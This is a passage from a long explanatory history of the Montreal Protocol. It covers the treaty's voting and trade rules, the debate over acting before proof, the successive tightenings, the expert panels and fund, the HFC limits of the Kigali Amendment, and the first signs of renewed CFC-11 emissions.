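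Governments rarely agree to let others change their obligations without their consent. The consumption test made this easier to accept, because small users could not outvote the big ones. The United States and the Community together could probably have blocked any adjustment they both disliked. The treaty also allowed no reservations, so a country could not join while exempting itself from some of its terms.

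The voting rules favoured stricter limits. The 50 percent cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the voting members, accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Inaction would therefore not stop the cut, as it had stopped EPA's plan for a cap in the early 1980s. Deeper cuts also needed a two-thirds vote, but the members in favour had to account for only half of total consumption.

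Benedick says that the negotiators designed the treaty as a process for narrowing uncertainty and adjusting the controls to match. This is close to the method Morone and Woodhouse recommended. The 1978 aerosol ban had also come with a promise of revision, but only the Protocol set a timetable for revision, a standing source of advice and a voting rule.

### Why a country would join

A country that stayed outside could enjoy a healthier ozone layer at other countries' expense, and perhaps attract CFC factories as well. The Protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members:

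- Within a year of the treaty's start, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members.
- From 1993 developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Other members could, but the exports would count as their own consumption.
- Within three years members had to draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of these too, except where a member objected to the list.
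- Within five years they had to decide whether they could also ban products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113. Experts later judged this impractical.

A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits, so the restrictions were aimed at countries that kept using CFCs freely.

Barrett has argued for years that these restrictions changed the choice each country faced. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) give a general model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. A small example with ten identical countries can illustrate it. A country that keeps using CFCs saves 5 units of money. Each country that gives them up provides 2 units of protection to every country, including itself. Trade with each of the other nine countries is worth 1 unit.

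Without trade restrictions, a country that joins gives up 5 units and gets back 2 from its own cut, so it loses 3 whatever the others do. Yet if all ten joined, each would receive 20 units of protection instead of the 5 it saves when nobody joins. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by staying out, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all joined.

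Now suppose that members and non-members cannot trade with each other. The table gives the total payoff to one country, depending on how many of the other nine have joined:

| Others that have joined | No trade ban: join | No trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| 6 | 23 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 29 | 32 | 29 | 23 |

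With a trade ban and nine other members, a country that joins gets 20 units from protection and 9 from trade, for a total of 29. If it stays out, it saves 5 and gets 18 from the others' protection, but it has nobody to trade with, so its total is 23. Joining is now better, as it is whenever there are more than six other members. With fewer than six, a country prefers to stay out.

A trade ban therefore works only if enough countries join at the start. A country that joined alone would lose all its trade and end up with 2 units instead of 14. Under the ban, two outcomes are stable, one in which every country joins and one in which none does, and countries need some way to reach the better one together.

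Barrett and Dannenberg think the Protocol's threshold for entry into force served this purpose. The treaty would start on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven countries or regional organisations, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. In the example, a treaty that started only with eight members would be safe to ratify early. If too few others followed, the early members would have no obligations and lose no trade, and once there were eight, each would do better inside than outside. Enough governments ratified the Protocol in time, although Britain deposited its ratification only on 16 December 1988. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested their model in a laboratory, with volunteers playing for points. Groups did better when the link to trade took effect only after a sufficient majority had voted for it than when any single player could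 impose it.

Threats to restrict trade often fail because carrying them out hurts the country that makes them. Barrett argues that the protocol's threat was credible because restricting trade would stop CFC production from moving abroad and undoing members' cuts. He reports that members never had to impose the restrictions. He also cites Ulrich Wagner's finding that ratification by some countries led others to ratify, as the model predicts.

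The example leaves out differences between countries. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it needed no trade threat. People with dark skin have a much lower risk of the skin cancers that ultraviolet light causes, so many developing countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, and the threat probably mattered more to them. But the threat covered only CFCs, halons and goods containing them, which might not have been enough to persuade a country with a large home market and its own factories to join. China and India did not sign in 1987, and joined after richer countries had agreed to pay for the change.

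### Did governments act before proof?

Benedick presents the Protocol as action ahead of the evidence, in which governments accepted real costs to guard against what he calls "speculative future dangers". He points out that, at the time of the talks, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the richer countries live. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The limited measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes, so the negotiators set it aside.

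Sunstein gives a less heroic explanation. The United States supported the treaty, he argues, because the expected benefits to Americans were enormous and the costs were small. He cites EPA's estimates, in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | The United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
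| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7 percent | 10.4 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50 percent | 49 percent | 1.2 percent |

Most of the benefit of cutting CFCs came from avoided skin cancer. EPA projected that skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut. If the United States had acted alone, it would only have delayed the damage, because other countries' emissions were growing, but even the delay would have been worth about 65 times its cost. The cuts would still have paid for themselves if EPA had overestimated the benefits fifty-fold.

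EPA's figures describe the Protocol's final terms, so the agency cannot have completed them until the negotiations were at least nearly over. The earlier study by the Council of Economic Advisers is better evidence of what persuaded the administration. Much of the benefit lay far in the future, and its present value depended on how heavily economists discounted it. At 2 percent a year, a dollar of benefit a century away is worth about 14 cents today, and at 5 percent it is worth less than one cent. The economist Stephen DeCanio, in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), says that officials recognised this as an ethical question. Once they decided to treat generations equally, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. A government that cared only about the next thirty years would have found the case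 much weaker.

Benedick and Sunstein disagree less than they seem to. EPA's estimate of five million deaths came from the same kind of uncertain atmospheric models that Benedick calls speculative. Putting a price on a predicted harm shows that acting to prevent it is worthwhile, even without proof that the harm will happen. This is a common argument for precaution. Regulation looked cheap, as Sunstein argues, but Benedick is right that its benefits were still uncertain.

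Cost-benefit analysis explains Europe's position less well. Europeans were just as vulnerable to skin cancer as Americans and could make cuts more cheaply. A careful calculation would probably have favoured strong controls there too, yet the European Community asked for a freeze. Sunstein concedes that its governments may not have understood their own costs and benefits. So it must also have mattered who did the calculations and whom they could persuade.

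In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas centres his account on an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Drawing on more than thirty-five interviews, he argues that the network gathered the evidence, took it to governments and companies, and helped write their policies. In his view, its greatest success was changing the positions of the United States and DuPont, which then altered the choices facing everyone else. The coalition Grundmann describes includes many of the same people, and Grundmann denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive.

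Haas explains well how an obscure chemical theory reached the people who could act on it, but not why they acted when they did. Many of the scientists and officials involved had been working on the issue since the 1970s, and they could not prevent the stall of the early 1980s. By 1987, CFC sales were growing again, EPA faced a legal deadline, American producers wanted common rules, and the Antarctic ozone hole had appeared. Grundmann's objection to Sunstein seems too strong, since Benedick, whose book Grundmann relies on, credits the economists' study with helping to settle the dispute in Washington.

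The ozone hole's influence on the negotiations is the hardest part to judge. Benedick's memory of the science is not always reliable. In the same testimony, he repeats the discredited story that satellite software rejected the low ozone readings. But he took part in the negotiations, and the dates support his claim that the negotiators could not treat the hole as proof. Sunstein, drawing on other historians, says that the hole's discovery "captured the public's imagination" and transformed the politics of the talks. DuPont's support for a freeze also came after the discovery. The negotiators could have left the hole out of their calculations and still been under pressure because of it.

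The Protocol describes its controls as "precautionary measures", which is accurate in the weak sense of precaution. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole or that ozone was thinning over populated regions. Governments acted on strong evidence of a mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone and on the frightening discovery of the hole, and they chose a cut that nearly all of them believed they could afford.

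## How the Protocol was tightened, 1990 to 2007

The 50 percent cut that governments agreed on in 1987 would not have stopped CFCs from accumulating. To see why, let B be the amount of a gas in the atmosphere, E the amount people release each year, and T the lifetime of the gas. The atmosphere loses B/T each year, so the stock stays level only if releases fall to B/T. That requires a cut of:

1 − B/(T × E)

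If a gas has a lifetime of 100 years, close to that of CFC-12, and its stock equals 15 years of releases, the cut needed to stop the stock from growing is 1 − 15/100, or 85 percent. The 15-year figure is realistic because it implies that the stock was growing by 5.7 percent a year before any cut, close to the growth of about 5 percent measured from 1978 to 1985. CFC-11 breaks down faster, so with the same stock a cut of about 71 percent would be enough.

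If every country had immediately halved its releases of CFC-12, the amount in the atmosphere would still have nearly doubled in fifty years and levelled off at more than three times its starting level. The treaty gave countries eleven years to make this cut, and developing countries ten more. The freeze that the European Community first offered would eventually have let the amount grow almost sevenfold. The 95 percent cut that the United States first proposed would have been enough to stop both gases from accumulating.

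EPA's cost-benefit analysis had projected an ozone loss of only 1.9 percent in 2050 under the 1987 terms, which made them look nearly adequate. In the models of the time, methane and carbon dioxide offset some of the ozone loss from chlorine, and the reactions on polar clouds were left out, which probably explains much of why the estimate was so low. The stock model needs no ozone chemistry, only a lifetime and two quantities that scientists could already estimate.

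### What each version would have done

The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998) compared successive versions of the treaty by the equivalent chlorine each would leave in the stratosphere in 2050. Equivalent chlorine combines chlorine and bromine, counting bromine more heavily because it destroys more ozone.

| Rules in force | Equivalent chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) |
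|---|---|
| None, with production growing 3 percent a year | 17 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 |
| London, 1990 | 4.6 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 2.2 |
| Vienna, 1995, and Montreal, 1997 | 2.0 |

The last figure is about the level of 1980. Under the 1987 terms alone, the load in 2050 would have been more than four times as high. Even the London version would have left more chlorine in 2050 than the stratosphere has ever held. According to the assessment, the peak came in 1997, at about 1.7 times the 1980 level.

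The original treaty accounts for the largest drop in the table, though the size of that drop depends on how fast production would have grown without controls. But the treaty only slowed the rise in chlorine. *Twenty Questions* (2022), a guide that accompanies the UN assessments, shows a projected long-term decline only from the Copenhagen version onwards. Even with that version, the 1998 assessment projected that chlorine would start rising again after 2050 unless members did more.

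The projections were also somewhat optimistic. Scientists now expect equivalent chlorine to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Old equipment and foams have released more of the chemicals than the forecasters assumed, and so have factories that use them as raw materials.

### Six rounds of changes

Between 1990 and 2007 members changed the schedules for chemicals already under control at six meetings, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, and amended the treaty itself at four of them. The main changes were:

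| Meeting | Chemicals added | Dates set or moved | Preceding assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride to end by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005; ten years later in developing countries | Ozone Trends Panel, 1988; first panel reports, 1989 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs, methyl bromide, hydrobromofluorocarbons | Halons to end by 1994; CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996; methyl bromide frozen at its 1991 level; HCFCs capped, then reduced from 2004 | 1991, with a 1992 supplement on methyl bromide |
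| Vienna, 1995 | None | Lower HCFC cap for richer countries; first HCFC limits for developing ones; tighter methyl bromide limits | 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | None | Methyl bromide to end by 2005, or 2015 in developing countries; licences for trade | 1994, with a 1997 technology report |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane | Limits on HCFC production as well as use | 1998 |
| Montreal, 2007 | None | HCFCs to end about a decade sooner, with nearly all production stopping by 2020, or 2030 in developing countries | 2006 |

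Official summaries differ on some details. EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, for instance, gives 1996 as the end date for halons, while UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* records that richer countries stopped in 1994.

HCFCs are CFC substitutes that still contain chlorine. They mostly break down before reaching the stratosphere, so a tonne of HCFC destroys 88 to 98 percent less ozone than a tonne of CFC-11. The London meeting required members only to report their use of HCFCs, and the Copenhagen meeting set a schedule for phasing HCFCs out.

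By the first review, members had the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel, which the negotiators had lacked in 1987. In a paper for a working group of members, UNEP reported that winter ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 3 to 5.5 percent between 1969 and 1988, and that known natural processes could not explain the loss.

The panel's findings also changed DuPont's position. Three senators had reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's old pledge, and on 4 March 1988 he told them that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production. This was roughly what it had promised in 1974, though by 1988 a treaty was about to shrink its market, and it expected to sell the replacements.

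In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs instead of halving them, and added other chemicals to the treaty. Of these, methyl chloroform had the quickest effect because it is short-lived. Chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked between mid-1992 and mid-1994. This was the treaty's first visible success, and it would have come years later without controls on methyl chloroform. In 1996, the decline in methyl chloroform was removing about 40 parts per trillion of chlorine a year, while the main CFCs were still adding 7 and HCFCs another 10.

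Before Copenhagen, scientists had also detected ozone losses in spring and summer, outside the tropics in both hemispheres. *Future Cl-Br Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of the 1991 assessment, calculated that the choice of phase-out schedules and substitutes would change peak chlorine by only about 0.2 parts per billion out of 4.1. But faster schedules could cut cumulative exposure to high chlorine by as much as 50 percent, and heavy use of HCFCs would add at most 20 percent to it. Cumulative exposure matters more than the peak for skin cancer, which depends on years of exposure to ultraviolet light. On these numbers, accepting HCFCs made sense, despite their flaws, if it let members give up CFCs sooner.

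The 1998 assessment reported that ozone over the middle latitudes had stopped falling after 1991, apart from a temporary loss caused by the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. In the northern winter and spring, it was 5.4 percent below its 1979 level, compared with the 7.6 percent implied by the previous assessment's trend. Falling estimates of ozone loss had helped to stall EPA's production cap in the early 1980s, but members tightened the rules again in 1999. The Antarctic hole was as deep as ever, and stopping the cuts would have required members to reverse schedules that companies were already following.

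Members could change a deadline faster than they could add a chemical, because a new deadline needed only an adjustment, which binds every member without ratification, while a new chemical needed an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. The London adjustments took effect in 1991 and the London amendment in 1992. It took until 2014 for every member to ratify all four amendments of the 1990s.

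### Experts who judged one use at a time

Tolba set up the first expert panels in 1988, and members endorsed them at a meeting in Helsinki the next year. The technology and economics panels soon merged, leaving three. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), a review of the panels' first decade, explains that the treaty separated assessment from political decisions, so the panels reported what was known and what was feasible, and governments decided what to do.

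The science panel relied on the participation of many scientists and on open review. For the 1998 report, 304 scientists from 35 countries wrote or reviewed chapters, and 73 people spent five days at Les Diablerets in Switzerland settling the conclusions. This made it hard for a government or company to assemble a rival group of experts of similar standing.

The technology panel took the less common approach of dividing the problem by use, with separate committees for aerosols, foams, halons, refrigeration and solvents, and later one for methyl bromide. A committee of engineers could judge whether a particular job still needed a particular chemical and, if so, for how long. National negotiators mostly could not judge this themselves, and in the 1970s the FDA had depended largely on what manufacturers told it.

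The halon phase-out shows how the committees worked. People had assumed that fire protection would be among the hardest uses to give up, but Andersen and colleagues report that 90 percent of halon emissions came from testing equipment and training firefighters. The halon committee's co-chairs, Gary Taylor and Thomas Morehouse, organised the research needed to stop testing and training with halon. Taylor also led the American committee that set standards for halon systems, and Morehouse ran the US Air Force's halon phase-out. Electronics experts from the solvents committee added that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment, and that companies could protect their data by storing copies elsewhere. Members then agreed to end halon production in 1994, two years before CFC production.

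Emissions continued after developed countries ended production. In 1996 the atmospheric concentration of Halon-1211 was still growing by almost 6 percent a year, probably because owners of fire extinguishers were releasing the halon stored in them and because developing countries, which had later deadlines, were making more.

Tolba encouraged the technology panel to recruit from industry and the armed forces, especially from organisations that had already pledged to give up the chemicals. These recruits could test alternatives in their own factories. They also had an interest in their competitors following, so the panel may have leaned towards optimism about what was feasible. Stephen Andersen, an EPA official who co-chaired both the panel and its solvents committee, helped write several of the accounts that praise it. Still, the phase-outs mostly met or beat their deadlines, which suggests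 that the panel did not exaggerate much. The European Union, for example, ended its use of CFCs and halons about a year early.

The panel also reviewed requests for essential-use exemptions, which the Protocol's members created at Copenhagen. A country could keep using a banned chemical if no feasible alternative existed and the use was either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. The best-known case was the asthma inhaler. In the late 1990s people used about 500 million inhalers a year for asthma and other lung disease, and the first models without CFCs had only recently gone on sale.

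These exemptions made stricter deadlines easier to accept because members could phase out the easier uses without waiting to solve the hardest one. According to UNEP's synthesis, work on essential uses of halons allowed members to consider an earlier end date. Exemptions also had time limits, so a company that received one still had a reason to look for a replacement.

### Paying developing countries to switch

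The 1987 treaty gave developing countries a ten-year delay but no firm promise of money. At the London meeting, members created the Multilateral Fund, which richer countries pay into. It began operating on an interim basis in 1991 and became permanent in 1993. Andersen and colleagues credit British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and India's environment minister with leading roles, although Britain had resisted strong controls a few years earlier and India had not yet joined the treaty.

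The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of avoiding the controlled chemicals. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs new equipment that would cost $1 million with CFCs and $1.4 million without them. The Fund would pay the $400,000 difference, and the owner would pay the rest. This limits donors' costs, but each project involves an argument about what the factory would otherwise have done.

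Recipients and donors did argue. UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) reprints a declaration from an October 1994 meeting in Nairobi, which complained that the Fund was becoming selective and restrictive. The declaration asked the Fund to count up to four years of higher operating costs, and asked for assurance that the technologies the Fund paid for would not face new restrictions a few years later.

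That worry was reasonable. In 1998, forty members, including the European Community, complained that the Fund had financed many projects using HCFCs, particularly HCFC-141b for foams, where better alternatives were available. The factories in these projects had accepted help to stop using one controlled chemical and now depended on another that members intended to phase out. When a treaty keeps tightening, those who comply early with whatever substitute is ready may have to switch again.

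Multinational companies, as well as money, influenced developing countries. In Thailand, an industry group found that multinationals, including several of its own members, used 80 to 90 percent of the country's ozone-depleting solvents to make exports. Those companies pledged to stop using the solvents abroad within a year of stopping at home. The treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries hardly mattered to these companies' factories, because the companies had already found alternatives.

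### Whether substitutes came before the rules

Edward Parson, a law professor and historian of the ozone negotiations, argues that a credible threat that ozone-depleting chemicals would be phased out led companies to develop substitutes, and that each advance then made a stricter limit possible. He disputes the claim, common among people who call ozone an easy case, that industry already had substitutes when governments imposed controls. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, makes the same case and calls the usual account "almost entirely wrong".

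Use of the solvent CFC-113 was growing quickly in the 1980s, and electronics companies considered it essential. They used it to clean circuit boards after soldering, because flux, a substance that helps solder stick, left a corrosive residue. Some American military specifications required ozone-depleting chemicals, so a supplier could not simply change its method.

In 1987 the NRDC published a list of the largest American emitters of CFCs, which included AT&T, IBM and the US Air Force. In January 1988, four months after governments signed the Protocol, AT&T announced a water-based method that cleaned electronics as well as CFC-113 did. AT&T, the Canadian company Nortel and Japan's Seiko Epson were among the first to pledge to give up CFC solvents. With EPA's help, AT&T and Nortel then formed a cooperative to develop and share replacements.

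Its members found that they could often skip the cleaning. Part of the idea came from engineers at Ford's factory in São Paulo, who had made a flux from local plants. After heating, it was less corrosive than the usual pine flux, so manufacturers could leave the residue on the board. Military buyers dropped their old specifications, and electronics companies told suppliers that they would stop buying parts made with the solvents.

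Both sides can find support in this history. AT&T must have begun its research before the treaty was signed, and the Brazilian flux already existed. But nobody had combined such methods into a replacement for CFC-113 that the whole industry could use, and companies had little reason to try while the solvent was cheap and legal. The prospect of controls and some public embarrassment gave them a reason.

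The sceptics are right about some other uses. More than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by the harm they do, was still in cosmetic and convenience sprays, which American companies had been making without CFCs for a decade. CFCs were also easy to replace in foam food packaging. Activists campaigned against the packaging in the late 1980s, and packaging companies agreed with the EPA and environmental groups to stop using CFCs within a year. They could because HCFC-22 was already available and the FDA quickly approved it for this use.

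Refrigeration and car air conditioning fit Parson's account better. In 1987 an EPA-assembled team of experts from five countries identified chemical alternatives and estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Companies still had to test the compounds for toxicity, build plants and redesign equipment. Before regulators had approved one of the compounds, HFC-134a, or anyone was producing it commercially, car makers jointly announced that they would adopt it. The announcement gave chemical companies enough confidence to invest. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, though it is a strong greenhouse gas.

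Governments set the London goal before industry could meet it, then brought it forward at Copenhagen once experts said that industry could. When members agreed at London to end CFC production by 2000, refrigerators using HFC-134a were not yet on sale. By Copenhagen they were, and the technology panel had concluded that substitutes would allow a virtual phase-out between 1995 and 1997. Members chose 1996. According to Andersen, Rockström and colleagues in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, leading firms had made impressive cuts even before the Protocol took effect in January 1989.

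The argument about which substitutes DuPont had ready may matter less than people assume. Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs or similar fluorine compounds replaced CFCs in only about 15 percent of their old uses. In the rest, users switched to different methods such as water cleaning, contained and reused the chemicals, or gave up products that people did not need. Most of these solutions came from the companies that used CFCs, so chemical makers could not have had them ready in 1987.

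### Where the tightening dragged

The limits on HCFCs were the first disappointment. Twenty-four countries declared in 1995 that members should tighten the new limits further, since alternatives were available for almost every use. At the 1997 meeting, a larger group regretted "the absence of any results on HCFCs". Richer members did not agree to an earlier phase-out until 2007, and then largely because HCFCs also warm the climate.

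That decision depended on evidence that Andersen, one of the panel's leaders, had helped produce. In 2006 he wanted the scientific assessment to include the Protocol's climate benefit, but it could include only peer-reviewed findings and nobody had published an estimate. He and several scientists, led by Guus Velders, wrote a paper estimating the benefit, and members had its findings when they negotiated in 2007. The peer-review requirement delayed useful evidence, though it also kept an untested claim out of the assessment.

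Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and shippers use to fumigate goods, took longer to phase out and had more exemptions. Scientists identified it as a significant threat to ozone in the early 1990s, and members froze its use in richer countries at the 1991 level. In 1994 the science panel called eliminating it the single most important step governments could still take to reduce future ozone loss. The gas lasts less than a year in the air, so cutting emissions would have helped almost at once.

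The science on methyl bromide was less settled than it had been for CFCs. The gas also has natural sources, and in 1998 scientists could identify sources for only about 60 percent of the methyl bromide that the oceans, soils and atmosphere appeared to be removing. They lowered their estimate of its potency in destroying ozone from 0.6 to 0.4 times that of CFC-11. Growers therefore had a fair reason to question how much a ban would achieve. But the technology panel had found alternatives for most uses, and the Protocol's members kept the 2005 deadline they had set in 1997.

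The parties also gave methyl bromide a more generous exemption than other chemicals. A country could ask for a "critical use" exemption if users such as strawberry growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. For other chemicals, it had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. The phase-out did not cover methyl bromide used for fumigation for quarantine or before shipment.

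The sociologist Brian Gareau blames the delay in phasing out methyl bromide on agricultural interests backed by Australia, Canada and the United States, according to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015). All three governments had signed a declaration in 1995 promising to limit methyl bromide to strictly necessary uses and phase it out as soon as possible. Large users of CFCs, such as AT&T and the car makers, had helped to speed up the CFC phase-out, but many growers wanted to keep using methyl bromide.

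The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) still listed emissions from quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation among those that members could eliminate to speed up the decline in equivalent chlorine. Canan and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that even the delayed cases have eventually been put right.

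## Two later problems: warming substitutes and illegal CFC-11 production

Each deadline for CFCs and HCFCs increased the demand for HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but trap heat. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, and that October the Protocol's members agreed to cut it. Less than two years later, scientists reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, although every country had promised to stop by 2010.

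### A substitute with a known fault

The treaty compares HFCs by global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne of gas traps over a century relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Gas | Where it comes from | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Old refrigerators and car air conditioners | 10,900 |
| HFC-134a | The replacement for CFC-12 in both | 1,430 |
| HFC-32 | Newer room air conditioners | 675 |
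| HFC-125 | Refrigerant blends | 3,500 |
| HFC-23 | Mostly a by-product of making HCFC-22 | 14,800 |

A kilogram of HFC-134a that leaks from a car warms the climate as much as 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is only about an eighth of the effect of the CFC-12 it replaced, so at first the switch helped the climate too. But demand for cooling was set to grow. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's UN staff, HFC emissions were on course to almost triple without controls, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

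Scientists had known since the mid-1970s that CFCs trap heat, and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, already covered HFCs. But Kyoto set limits only for richer countries, and the limits applied to several gases combined, so a government could let HFC emissions grow if it cut those of another gas. The ozone treaty set an end date for HCFCs but not for HFCs. Its members started discussing limits on HFCs in 2009 and took seven years to agree. For much of that time, India and China argued that HFCs belonged in the climate talks, so the delay had more to do with who should act, and under which treaty, than with doubts about the science.

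### How an ozone treaty came to cover HFCs

The legal case for including HFCs relied on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which requires members to protect people and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in climate. This reading is somewhat strained, since the convention concerns harm from changes to the ozone layer, which HFCs do not deplete.

The practical case seems stronger. The treaty's phase-outs had caused much of the growth in HFCs, and its members already dealt with the same industries through expert committees, import licences and a fund. The treaty also controlled production and consumption, which officials can count at factories and ports, whereas the climate treaties control emissions, which for HFCs means leaks from hundreds of millions of machines.

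The Kigali Amendment sets limits in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a company can stay within its share by switching to a gas that causes less warming. The allowance for one tonne of HFC-134a covers about two tonnes of HFC-32. The schedule divides countries into four groups. Each baseline combines past HFC use with part of a country's old HCFC allowance, according to *Kigali Amendment*, an industry association's summary.

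| Countries | Baseline | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most richer countries | HFCs in 2011–2013, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian countries | HFCs in 2011–2013, plus 25% of HCFC baseline | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
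| Most developing countries, including China | HFCs in 2020–2022, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | HFCs in 2024–2026, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

The ten hot countries got extra time because some substitutes work less well at high temperatures. Unlike with CFCs, countries never have to eliminate HFCs completely, and the early "freeze" for developing countries can still allow their use to grow. Suppose a country used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2020–2022 and had an HCFC baseline of 100 units. Its HFC baseline would be 165 units, so it could increase its use by 65 percent and still comply. The baseline years also came after the agreement, which gave countries a reason to use more HFCs until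 those years ended. The HCFC allowance made sense, though, because these countries were giving up HCFCs at the same time and would need replacements.

Trade restrictions helped bring countries into the original treaty. The Kigali Amendment's trade restrictions do not begin until 2033, fourteen years after it took effect, so until then it has to attract members without them.

### What Kigali should achieve, and its state in 2026

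The Secretariat expects the schedule to prevent emissions equal to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, which would avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised by NOAA, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100, excluding HFC-23. Officials sometimes claim a full degree. That figure includes the warming avoided by saving electricity with more efficient machines, which the amendment does not require. How much warming this would avoid depends on how quickly power stations stop burning fossil fuels.

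By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 included Algeria, Libya and Sudan. Some large users joined late. *Looking back on 2025*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration, lists Saudi Arabia and Pakistan among that year's new members.

Compliance has been good so far. An earlier draft of the Ozone Secretariat's briefing *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that all but one of the richer members met their targets for 2019 and 2024. Nearly all developing countries with a 2024 freeze met it too, although a few found errors in their baseline data and asked to revise the data. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries the decline began before any rule required it, which is encouraging but means the rules have hardly tested those countries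 yet.

The United States helped negotiate the amendment under President Obama but ratified it only in 2022. By then Congress had passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which requires EPA to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Many American manufacturers supported the law because they expected to sell the replacements. EPA later restricted which HFCs companies could put into new equipment, and in 2025 it proposed to relax some of those restrictions, including ones for supermarkets. Congress wrote the national limits into the law, so EPA cannot loosen them in the same way. If EPA lets companies keep installing machines that need strongly warming HFCs, more machines will depend on a shrinking supply.

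Money is a more immediate concern in developing countries. The treaty's technology panel estimated that its Multilateral Fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported during the negotiations. Members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. This is roughly half the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. The first real cuts for most developing countries begin in 2029.

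HFC-23 is a different problem, because factories are supposed to destroy it as far as practicable and some apparently are not doing so. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry summary of the UN panel's work, puts the gap between reported emissions and those inferred from atmospheric measurements at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023, equivalent to about 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Members responded in Kigali by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking the panel for more analysis.

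### How scientists noticed the new CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam, and the gas escapes slowly from old foam in buildings and refrigerators. In 2008 these stocks, called banks, held about 1.4 million tonnes. Countries reported almost no production from 2006 on. As the banks emptied, emissions should have fallen and the amount in the air declined faster and faster.

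Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had instead slowed. The concentration fell by a steady 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 parts per trillion a year from 2015 to 2017.

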